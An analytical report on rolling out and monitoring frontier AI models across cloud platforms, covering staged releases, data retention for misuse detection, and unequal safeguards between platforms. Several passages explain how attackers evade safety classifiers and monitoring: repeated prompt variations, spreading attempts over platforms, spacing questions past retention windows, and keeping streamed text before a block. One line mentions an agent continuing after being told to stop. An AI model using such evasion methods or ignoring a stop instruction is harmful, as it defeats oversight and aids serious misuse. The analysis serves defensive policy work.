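CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature released in February. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. The tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike released four configurations for the feature in March and April, also with no specific value in that field, and all of them worked. One of the July configurations required a specific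 value there, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this exposed the mismatch, because no configuration had yet triggered it. The configurations themselves were not released in stages. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 configuration updates a day and had sent them "to all customers in one session".

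An AI developer could release a model in careful stages and still make the mistake of later giving every user a new system prompt or safety classifier at once. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but afterwards concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

A staged release would have helped CrowdStrike greatly, because the fault appeared quickly and was unmistakable. If the first stage had contained 1% of the affected machines, and the company had checked them before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Starting with CrowdStrike's own computers might have spared customers altogether.

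CrowdStrike has since adopted canarying, which ACM Queue (2018) defines as a partial and time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation of whether the change is safe. Configuration updates that pass this first test go to larger and larger groups, and CrowdStrike collects data for a while after each step. Customers can get updates early, at general release or later, or refuse them.

Meyers warned that customers who delay updates don't get the latest information about threats, and said that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice even when an update is urgent. Letting customers delay updates to avoid a bad one can therefore also delay one they need. With an AI model, the urgent update may be a correction to the model, so a developer needs a way to correct it on every platform without going through the slow steps of its release.

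### How often do staged rollouts catch faults?

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors software updates as they spread through Microsoft's Azure cloud and stops those that seem to be causing trouble. Updates pass through three smaller environments, called Stage, Canary and Pilot, before full production. More than 300 updates may be under way on the same day, so the system compares the time and place of each fault with all of them to work out which one is responsible. A quick check, covering the hour before and after an update, gives a decision in about five minutes. A slower check covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

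Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Its alarms were right 92.4% of the time, and it stopped 99.2% of the suspicious updates before production. No bad update of this kind caused a high-impact outage, though this doesn't rule out smaller ones. These results are impressive, but Microsoft's own staff measured them.

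The length of a stage mattered as well as the number of machines in it. Most catastrophic faults on Azure appear within an hour of an update, but one network update caused crashes in Canary 24 to 72 hours afterwards, which a one-day stage would have missed.

Engineers also had to believe the warning. When Gandalf blocked another update in Canary, the team responsible said the failures were unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the block. The second stage, Pilot, gave the team a chance to reconsider. Gandalf blocked the update again, and this time the team investigated and found that its update had caused the failures. OpenAI also had a plausible reason to discount a warning from its expert testers, but its update went from a small trial to everyone within about a day, leaving little time to reconsider.

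A staged model release is unlikely to match Azure's detection rates. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common (11.0% compared with 3.8%), and incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control.

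Part of this gap may have closed since then, because almost half the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. But some of the difficulty comes from the models themselves. About one in seven of the serious incidents involved invalid output, which users often had to report.

Gandalf looks for signs of trouble that computers record automatically, such as crashes, restarts and failed requests. A model that gives dangerous medical advice still returns a normal reply on time, so none of these signs appear. A model's failures can also be hard to reproduce, because the same question may get a harmless answer many times and a harmful one once. Attackers can also hide from testers, a problem that ordinary software bugs don't pose.

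Correcting a model is easier in one respect than correcting CrowdStrike's update, for which CrowdStrike and its customers had to repair the customers' computers. The company that hosts a model can restore an earlier version without such repairs. But restoring it does not undo what the model has already done. Code that the model wrote may still be running, and an attacker may have saved instructions it gave. For severe misuse, the number of failures is a poor measure of harm, because one of the first ten failures in the worked example could do more damage than the other 209 together. A slower rollout does not prevent those ten unless the developer also watches its early users more closely.

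## Who can see misuse when one model runs on several clouds?

On some clouds, a developer can't see what its early users do, so it can't watch them closely. Until June 2026, Anthropic had no access to what customers typed into Claude on Amazon Bedrock. It then demanded access for its most capable models, customers objected, and by September AWS was again withholding the text from Anthropic.

### One request at a time, or many together

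A company can look for misuse by running a safety classifier on each request while serving it. This takes moments, and the company can discard the text afterwards. It can also keep requests for a while and analyse many of them together, which takes longer but can reveal patterns.

Checking each request separately misses misuse that looks harmless in any single request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security consultant might ask either question, and an honest one might well ask both, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

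Persistent attacks are also hard to spot one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose, for illustration, that each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. After 300 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300), even though the classifier blocks about 297 of them. Anyone who could see the whole series would probably have closed the account much earlier.

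Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief's requests may look ordinary, so the best clue is a change from how the customer normally uses the model. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes another case, in which an AI agent continues a task after its user tells it to stop. A monitoring system needs both the user's instruction and the agent's later actions to recognise this.

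Monitoring over time needs some record of earlier requests, but not necessarily their full text. In early June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a system that scored prompts and outputs with classifiers and used the scores to look for recurring behaviour. AWS stored no prompts or outputs, and no person read them, but it might share the scores with the models' developers.

Storing classifier scores intrudes on customers much less than storing their text, but the scores record only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. If a new kind of attack is discovered later, investigators can't use earlier scores to check whether it had already happened, unless the classifier happened to measure something relevant.

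Zero data retention leaves no stored text to check for misuse. Banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations often want this arrangement so that there is no record to leak or hand over. A model's developer may also have no access to the cloud where the model runs. AWS puts each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. So even if AWS kept every prompt, Anthropic could not read them unless AWS agreed to share them.

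### Anthropic asks for the text

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform. It applied the same rule to later models with similar capabilities, and it calls the whole group Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by late November: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the matching versions of Mythos.

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention terms, whether they bought Claude directly or through a cloud. They could keep those terms for older models, but had to accept retention to use the new ones. People on Claude's consumer plans saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

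On Bedrock, customers could call Fable 5 only after choosing a setting named "provider_data_share". This setting allowed AWS to keep their prompts and outputs and share them with Anthropic, whose rules included human review. AWS warned near the end of its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Customers had often chosen Bedrock because AWS promised not to share their inference data with model developers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, that promise got Bedrock through companies' purchasing and legal reviews. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value lay in its neutral position between customers and developers. He wrote that without this neutrality, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

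Farris's main legal point was that Anthropic had become a sub-processor, a company that handles data on behalf of the supplier the customer hired. Customers would have to amend contracts, update their lists of sub-processors and reconsider their legal basis for each use of the model. InfoQ quoted a German user who called the change a "deal breaker". Another user, who had health data, had a contract with AWS that US law requires for such data, but had none with Anthropic.

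Farris also worried that the US government could demand the data under the CLOUD Act, which covers data held by American companies. AWS is an American company too, which weakens the argument. But the government would now have 30 days of stored text to ask for, and a second company might have to respond to a demand.

It wasn't clear where the text would be stored. AWS said the text would leave its boundary, while Anthropic said retained data from Bedrock would stay in AWS. Farris thought both statements could be true if AWS stored the text and Anthropic's systems and reviewers read it there, but neither company had confirmed this in writing.

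AWS made matters worse by introducing the setting without warning security teams. Anyone with the right kind of key could switch on sharing for a whole account with one command. The account's activity log could record the change under an unfamiliar source, so a company's monitoring tools might miss it. AWS withdrew both models three days later, at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive. InfoQ advised customers who had opted in during those three days to restore their old settings.

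### AWS takes over the reviewing

AWS later changed the arrangement so that its own staff do the reviewing. When it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, AWS told customers to choose a new setting, "aws_review", and said the model did not require sharing with Anthropic.

The change seems to date from late August. A 31 July copy of AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention* for its separate European cloud does not list the new setting. *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that AWS deleted the sentence about transferring content to Anthropic between 21 August and 2 September. According to ConductAtlas, AWS had prepared part of the new arrangement on 1 June, when it amended the same terms to let its abuse detection systems store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days.

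As of 23 November, the main edition of AWS's *Data retention* applies the new rule to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Under this rule, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, may review them, and does not share them with Anthropic. Customers who chose the old setting can leave it on, but AWS now treats it the same as the new one. Customers can also limit the setting to a single project. AWS still stores nothing from older models such as Opus 4.8, even in a project that allows review.

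A November copy of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, again for the European cloud, gives more detail about Fable 5 and 5.1. Automated systems analyse all the stored traffic, and AWS staff may read whatever a classifier has flagged. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account's owner to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend access if the owner doesn't answer or breaks the terms. This should work well when an employee has been careless or a thief has stolen a key, but if the account's owner is the attacker, the email alerts them that AWS is suspicious.

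AWS's launch post for Fable 5.1 doesn't explain the change, but the objections in June are an obvious possible reason. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access but now depends on AWS to do it. AWS knows its customers better than Anthropic does, while Anthropic probably knows more about what its models can do and how people have tried to misuse them elsewhere. Ideally, a reviewer would have both kinds of knowledge.

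It is also unclear how much AWS tells Anthropic. In its November documentation, AWS rules out sharing stored text but no longer mentions the classifier scores it said in June it might share. This weakens the case for releasing a new model to a few Bedrock customers first to look for misuse, because the developer will learn only what AWS or those customers choose to pass on.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

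On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a different answer to the same complaint. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. The customer's own staff receive and investigate the alerts, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the text.

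The customer can choose its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review independently of one another. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of them, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and the three large clouds, and that it spoke with every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. One bank says in the announcement that it keeps the data while Anthropic operates the detection.

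The customer also has to handle the alerts, a queue that Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes as "now yours to staff". A large bank already has people who do this kind of work, but a smaller company might leave alerts unread for days. A company that was itself misusing the model could ignore them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether Anthropic would also learn of an alert, or what it would do if a customer failed to act.

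In September, Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases and make it broadly available later in the autumn. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes the rollout as under way. But in early November, AWS's European documentation described customer-controlled storage and keys as plans, and on 24 November Anthropic was still writing about EFS in the future tense. Some customers may have EFS by now, but it doesn't seem to be broadly available.

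In the meantime, eligible customers can use the three Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. AWS has said this will last until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but there is no stored text to analyze later.

This is an awkward compromise for Anthropic, whose public risk report in August called retention "essential" for catching attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic has reduced the risk by choosing which customers are included and excluding the services they offer to the public. That should help against malicious users, but it does much less against someone with a stolen key, because the thief is trusted as if they were the customer. Anthropic can end the arrangement if it finds misuse, but finding it will be harder without stored text.

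### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had announced its own scheme, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The company agreed with Anthropic that some risks become visible only over several interactions, but said its staff didn't need to read customers' text to find them.

By default, OpenAI keeps the prompts and responses sent through its API for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Approved customers can have zero data retention instead. With Private Safety Processing, those customers keep the content in storage they control, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When the systems find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. The customer may then share some of the text with OpenAI, for example to appeal a suspension.

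The clearest difference from Anthropic's published plan is that OpenAI receives an alert. OpenAI can act against a customer that ignores its alerts, including one that is misusing the model deliberately. But it has to decide without reading the conversation, so it may struggle to tell a criminal from a company testing its own security. An honest customer can clear this up by sharing the text. OpenAI might reasonably suspect a customer that refuses, although some firms have legal reasons to refuse.

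OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain exactly how an automated system can read text that only the customer can decrypt. Something has to process the text in readable form, and the scheme's privacy depends on who controls that step. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers to one.

By 23 November, OpenAI listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing among the options for its API. It can also withdraw ordinary zero data retention for a particular customer and model. In some cases it then keeps encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, it may keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. In both cases, it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to innocent customers but also warns anyone misusing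 the model to be careful.

For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except a few with published weights, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. It stores this traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. AWS says it does not share the stored text with OpenAI. These details come from the European edition of AWS's documentation.

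Keeping only flagged traffic is better for customers' privacy, but it would probably miss the attack in Houze's example. If neither of the attacker's two questions looks suspicious alone, AWS keeps neither, so a later analysis cannot connect them. AWS could make the classifier flag more requests, but it would then be closer to keeping all traffic.

### What each company keeps

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone sending private data to an AI service should be able to find out where the company stores the data, for how long, and what it does with the data. The table gives the published answers as of November 2026. The rows for OpenAI models on Bedrock and for AWS's alerts rely on the European documentation.

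| Service and models | Text kept for monitoring | Where | How long | Who reviews it | Who gets alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform and Claude Platform on AWS, Covered Models | All | With Anthropic | 30 days, or longer if flagged | Automated systems, then approved Anthropic staff | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable models | All | AWS | Up to 30 days | Automated systems, then AWS staff | AWS, which may contact the customer |
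| Google Cloud, Covered Models | All | Google Cloud | 30 days | Not stated by Anthropic | Not stated by Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, Covered Models | All | Not stated for Fable 5.2 | 30 days | Presumably Anthropic, which operates the models | Presumably Anthropic |
| Fable models with temporary zero data retention | None | Nowhere | Not applicable | Nobody after the request | Nobody after the request |
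| Claude with EFS | Activity data | Customer's cloud account, if chosen | A rolling window of unstated length | Automated systems, then the customer's staff | The customer |
| OpenAI API, default terms | All | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Content from related interactions | Storage the customer controls | Not stated | Automated systems, then the customer's staff | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
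| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic only | AWS | Up to 30 days | Automated systems | AWS |

It is not entirely clear how long AWS keeps text from Covered Models on Bedrock. Anthropic describes 30 days as the minimum for these models, while AWS calls it the maximum. Both can be right only if AWS always keeps the text for exactly 30 days.

### Is the privacy cost worth paying?

Anthropic defends retaining conversations partly by citing its controls on the data. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic also says it has never trained a model on business customers' data without explicit permission.

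In the risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. That makes it hard to believe the policy was a commercial trick, but it doesn't show that the policy works. Anthropic says it has seen "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, but its announcement includes no figure for the attacks it caught only because it had stored the text. Without that figure, customers have to trust Anthropic about the policy's main benefit, even though they can clearly see its drawbacks.

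The case for analysing requests together is still fairly strong, because two rivals with opposite commercial messages agree on it. But both companies have now designed systems that don't require the developer's own staff to read the text, so the case for giving staff that access is weaker. Much of the anger in June was about that access and about AWS introducing it overnight, so announcing something like EFS earlier might have prevented much of the anger.

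But moving the text into the customer's cloud solves only part of the privacy problem. A thief who breaks into that account could find weeks of prompts that would not exist under true zero data retention. The customer's lawyers may worry about this as much as they did about Anthropic.

A fixed retention period also limits what monitoring can find. An attacker who asks one suspicious question every six weeks will never have two in the same 30-day window. Keeping flagged text for longer helps only if some of the questions trigger a flag. Few attackers are likely to be this patient, but the well-funded groups that worry Anthropic most, such as state-sponsored espionage groups, probably are.

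### One attacker on three platforms

Suppose that every company closes an account after blocking 200 of its requests in a month. The attacker with 300 variations of a prompt would lose an account that sent them all through one platform. If he sends 100 through Anthropic, 100 through Bedrock and 100 through Google Cloud, he keeps all three accounts and still has a 95% chance of success. (This assumes that every platform has the same safeguards, which isn't always true.)

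He could also open three accounts on one platform, but the company running it might link them by their payment details or network addresses. If the accounts were on different platforms, nobody could link them unless the companies compared records. Attackers do work across platforms. Anthropic has reported large-scale illicit copying of its models' outputs, both on its own service and elsewhere.

Anthropic justified retaining data by arguing that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. The same argument applies to misuse spread over many platforms, but under the new arrangement on Bedrock, Anthropic cannot compare the text there with its own records. It can still see a good deal elsewhere because it handles retained data from its own API and from Claude Platform on AWS, operates Claude on Foundry, and keeps the prompts that programmers send to Fable 5.2 through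 GitHub Copilot.

AWS sees less of how Claude is used, but it can also see use of other companies' models. If an attacker used a GPT model for one step and Claude for the next, both through Bedrock, AWS would be the only company serving both. It could in principle connect the steps, although it keeps the GPT text only if a classifier flags it. AWS also reviews some traffic in its own coding tool, Kiro. According to ConductAtlas, the terms have warned since September that when users choose certain models, AWS may keep what they type and have people read it.

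A business customer could assemble the most complete record of its own use. If it buys Claude through three clouds and keeps all the logs, its security team can search them together. This would help the customer find a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but it would not help find an attacker who opens his own accounts.

Misuse is also harder to detect and stop when customers build their own products on a model. One Shopify merchant's suspicious requests, for example, could be lost among those of many others, and cutting off Shopify's account would punish every merchant. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. These customers are best placed to identify the user, but they may lack the skill or staff to recognise a cyberattack.

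### What companies tell one another

Companies in the United States already have a common place to report images of child sexual abuse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. AWS may report material it detects on Bedrock to the center, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for review and reporting even under zero data retention. The center can therefore receive reports from different companies and connect them. AI companies have no equally settled arrangement for suspicious prompts about cyberattacks or biology. One would be harder to design because such prompts are often innocent and always open to interpretation.

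The companies do share some information about threats. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Anthropic has also proposed a framework with the large clouds for scoring jailbreaks, which would help them agree on which ones are serious. Companies can use this kind of information to decide what to look for, but AWS may still not know that an account it considers mildly suspicious belongs to someone Anthropic banned last week.

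Private Safety Processing suggests how companies might share alerts about misuse without exchanging conversations. If OpenAI can act on the category and severity of an alert, a cloud provider could send the same two facts to the model's developer. To connect alerts from several clouds, the developer would also need something that identifies the user, such as a payment detail or a network address. Customers who objected to sharing their prompts may object to this too, with good reason, because one mistaken alert could make an innocent company lose access on every platform at once.

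## Does the same model have the same safeguards everywhere?

Every copy of a model has had the same training, but much of the protection on Anthropic's newest models comes from separate software, which has differed between platforms at least once. An attacker who can open accounts on several platforms will prefer the one with the weakest safeguards.

### What is in the model and what is around it

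Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so its effects are present in every copy, whichever company runs it. To change how the model itself refuses, the developer has to train it further and send the new version to every company that runs a copy.

Safety classifiers are separate systems, so they don't come with the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the classifiers, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It says the safeguards keep Fable 5 from giving attackers that advantage. A company that ran Fable 5 without its classifiers would therefore offer something close to Mythos 5.

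A developer can improve a classifier without retraining the main model, so the classifier is usually quicker to change. But the new version still has to be installed everywhere the model runs. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS presumably has to install it, because Anthropic cannot enter the account that holds its models.

In August 2026, a safeguard update reached some platforms before others. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August in its apps and on its own API. Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were "to follow", according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. For a while, Fable 5 might have answered a biology question in the Claude app and refused the same question on Bedrock. Anthropic itself operates Claude on Foundry and on Claude Platform on AWS, so slow partners can't fully explain the delay. In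 October, the help page still gave no date for the cloud platforms, but it may not have been updated.

This difference was fairly harmless. Anthropic meant the update to block fewer innocent questions, so cloud customers kept the stricter version for longer. If the update had blocked a jailbreak instead, attackers could have kept using that jailbreak through the cloud platforms.

Some safeguards are in the software that receives requests. Anthropic prevents users from editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, to stop rivals from extracting that reasoning and training their own models on it. This protection also applies on Bedrock, where, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers must send earlier turns back unchanged or they get an error.

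Each platform also has its own rules about who may use the model and how much. AWS gives every account a quota and may adjust it based on payment history or fraudulent use. A company that builds a product on Claude usually writes a system prompt, which can narrow what the model will discuss. Anthropic can't on its own change a partner's quotas or a customer's instructions.

Safeguards can also differ between users of the same platform, because Anthropic adjusts them for members of its cybersecurity and life sciences programmes. Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic presumably allows this because a code-scanning product gives an attacker less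 freedom than an open-ended chat.

### What happens to a blocked request

Suppose the programmer who used Fable 5.2 to find a bug now asks it for code that exploits the bug, to prove to her colleagues that the bug is serious. Fable's classifiers block such requests, along with penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences) and most biology research tasks.

In most of Anthropic's own apps, her request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. If a biology classifier had blocked it, it would go to Opus 5. Anthropic says that users of Fable 5 and 5.1 then see a notice that the model has changed and the name of the model that wrote the answer, and that the conversation stays with Opus until they switch back. If she turns off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until she edits the request or picks another model. Opus has its own safeguards and may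 also refuse.

Programmers who use Anthropic's API don't get this switch by default. Instead, the API returns a reply marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. Customers can add a setting that makes the API retry the request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists this setting as available on Anthropic's API and on the Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud. An earlier version, from June, explicitly excluded Bedrock.

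When Fable 5.1 refuses a request on Bedrock, the customer's own software has to retry it with another model. AWS tells customers to treat refusals as "a primary response path", because Fable 5.1 refuses materially more often than earlier models. Anthropic provides code that handles the retry on any platform, but the customer has to install it and list the models to try. AWS offers a credit that makes some retries cheaper if the customer uses it within five minutes, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*.

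The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found the same limit when it built its testing software, Inspect. According to AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect can use the automatic retry only on Anthropic's API. On Bedrock, Google Cloud and Azure, Inspect ignores the retry setting and shows a warning.

The Bedrock instructions cover Fable 5 and 5.1. Fable 5.2 probably works the same way, since Anthropic tells its API customers to configure the fallback themselves.

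GitHub doesn't say in its launch notice what Copilot does with a blocked request. Anthropic's list of products with automatic switching for Fable 5 and 5.1 includes Claude for Microsoft 365 but not Copilot. GitHub presumably decides whether Copilot tries another model or shows the programmer a refusal.

For most people, these differences affect only convenience, because the classifier is meant to stop Fable from answering on every platform. But a customer who writes the retry code also chooses the second model, which on Bedrock could be another company's model with different safeguards. Classifiers also sometimes act after the model has begun its answer. Anthropic tells customers to discard the unfinished text, but if the answer was streaming, an attacker's software has already received it and can keep it.

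The API also reports blocked requests as successful, so a company that monitors only errors would not notice if blocks became much more common after an update.

Even identical classifiers won't block equally often on every platform, because they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. The programmer's question might pass in a chat app but be blocked in a coding tool that sends a file of attack code with it. The classifier that Anthropic added after a suspension in June 2026 is also likely to affect coding tools more than other platforms, because it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

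### What Copilot's administrators control

GitHub (2026) introduced Fable 5 in June with the same gradual rollout and administrator's switch that it later used for Fable 5.2. Each switch is named for a single model, so an administrator who accepted Fable 5 apparently decides again about Fable 5.2. Even an enterprise approved for zero data retention must enable the model.

The setting is mainly a way to get consent. An administrator who turns it on acknowledges that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs by default. The setting also lets a cautious company wait a few weeks to see how a new model behaves elsewhere, or withhold the model from employees altogether.

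Requiring an administrator's approval does little to stop a deliberate attacker, who could buy a Copilot Pro+ or Max subscription instead. Both plans also offer Fable 5.2, and GitHub mentions no administrator's approval for them.

### Three faults in August 2025

People using the same named model on different platforms can also get different behaviour because of a fault that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025. The report describes no misuse.

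Anthropic was serving Claude through its own API, Bedrock and Google Cloud, using three kinds of chip: AWS's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind needs its own adjustments to the software that runs the model. Anthropic aimed to give users the same quality on every platform.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more to the wrong servers.

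The second was a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. It occasionally made the model choose a very unlikely token (a word or part of a word). Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault emerged when Anthropic tried to fix an older problem on TPUs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks from the likelier ones. On TPUs, many chips share this work. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic worked around the problem in December 2024, then removed the workaround in late August 2025 when it introduced what it thought was a proper fix. Removing it exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest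 tokens quickly. With certain models and batch sizes, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | When Anthropic corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, from 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Less than 0.0004% | Fix began on 4 September; complete by 16 September, or 18 September on Bedrock |
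| Unlikely tokens, from 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not given | Not affected | Not affected | 2 September |
| Faulty shortcut, from late August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; share not given | Not affected | Not affected | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The report doesn't specify a platform for the 0.8% and 16% figures, but the much lower figures for the clouds suggest that these two describe Anthropic's own service. If so, a Sonnet 4 request was about 90 times as likely to go to the wrong server on Anthropic's service in its worst hour as on Bedrock at its peak. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

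Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, and deployed the fix for that fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups, but the tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially if the user hadn't reported them. The symptoms varied between platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no single cause, and engineers didn't immediately connect the spike on 29 August with that day's traffic change. The faulty shortcut was particularly hard to find because its behaviour could change when engineers switched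 on their debugging tools.

A safety classifier is also an AI system that runs on chips, so a similar fault could presumably weaken it on one platform but not the others. People would probably take longer to notice, because an attacker who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it, whereas users complain when Thai characters appear in an English answer.

### How to test whether safeguards are equal

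A fair test of whether the safeguards are equal would send the same prompts to every platform, with the same files and instructions attached. Comparing how often each platform blocks its customers would not show this, because the customers ask for different things. For each prompt, the tester would record whether a classifier blocked it, whether the model itself refused, and which model wrote any answer, since the tester might otherwise mistake an answer from Opus for one from Fable.

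The prompts would need to include harmless requests, because platforms can also differ in how often they wrongly block those. The tester would have to repeat the comparison after every classifier update and every significant server change. In 2025, the share of misdirected requests rose twentyfold after a change unrelated to the model.

A useful test would also have to be large. Suppose the classifiers stop 99% of harmful requests on one platform and 97% on another, so three times as many get through on the second. A tester would need about 770 harmful prompts on each platform for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

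Rare faults are much harder to find. At Bedrock's peak rate of 0.18%, a tester would need to send about 1,700 requests to have a 95% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. At the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's figure for Google Cloud, the tester would need to send about 750,000. The tester would still have to recognise the bad answer.

An outside tester would also want permission first, because hundreds of requests for exploits or dangerous biology look like an attack, and a platform might reasonably suspend the account. On every platform, customers pay for blocked biology requests even when they receive no answer. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but honest testers are charged too.

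Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are just as robust. But it measured the fall in its own products, claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, so a Bedrock customer can't assume the same improvement. UK AISI and two other outside groups, Frontier Design and METR, tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security. These tests provide little evidence about whether the classifiers that run beside the model work equally well on each cloud.

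Anthropic may already have some of the missing figures. It said in its 2025 report that it held every version of a model to strict equivalence standards, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It could add a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts to those tests and publish the block rate for each platform, without revealing the prompts. Customers could then check whether their platform was behind, but attackers could too, so Anthropic and its partners would need to close any serious gap before publishing the figures.

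## What happens when a model must be corrected or withdrawn everywhere?

A developer that finds a gap in a model's safeguards has to change a model that people are already using, partly through companies the developer doesn't control. The most drastic change is to withdraw the model. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrawing it from every platform three days after launch.

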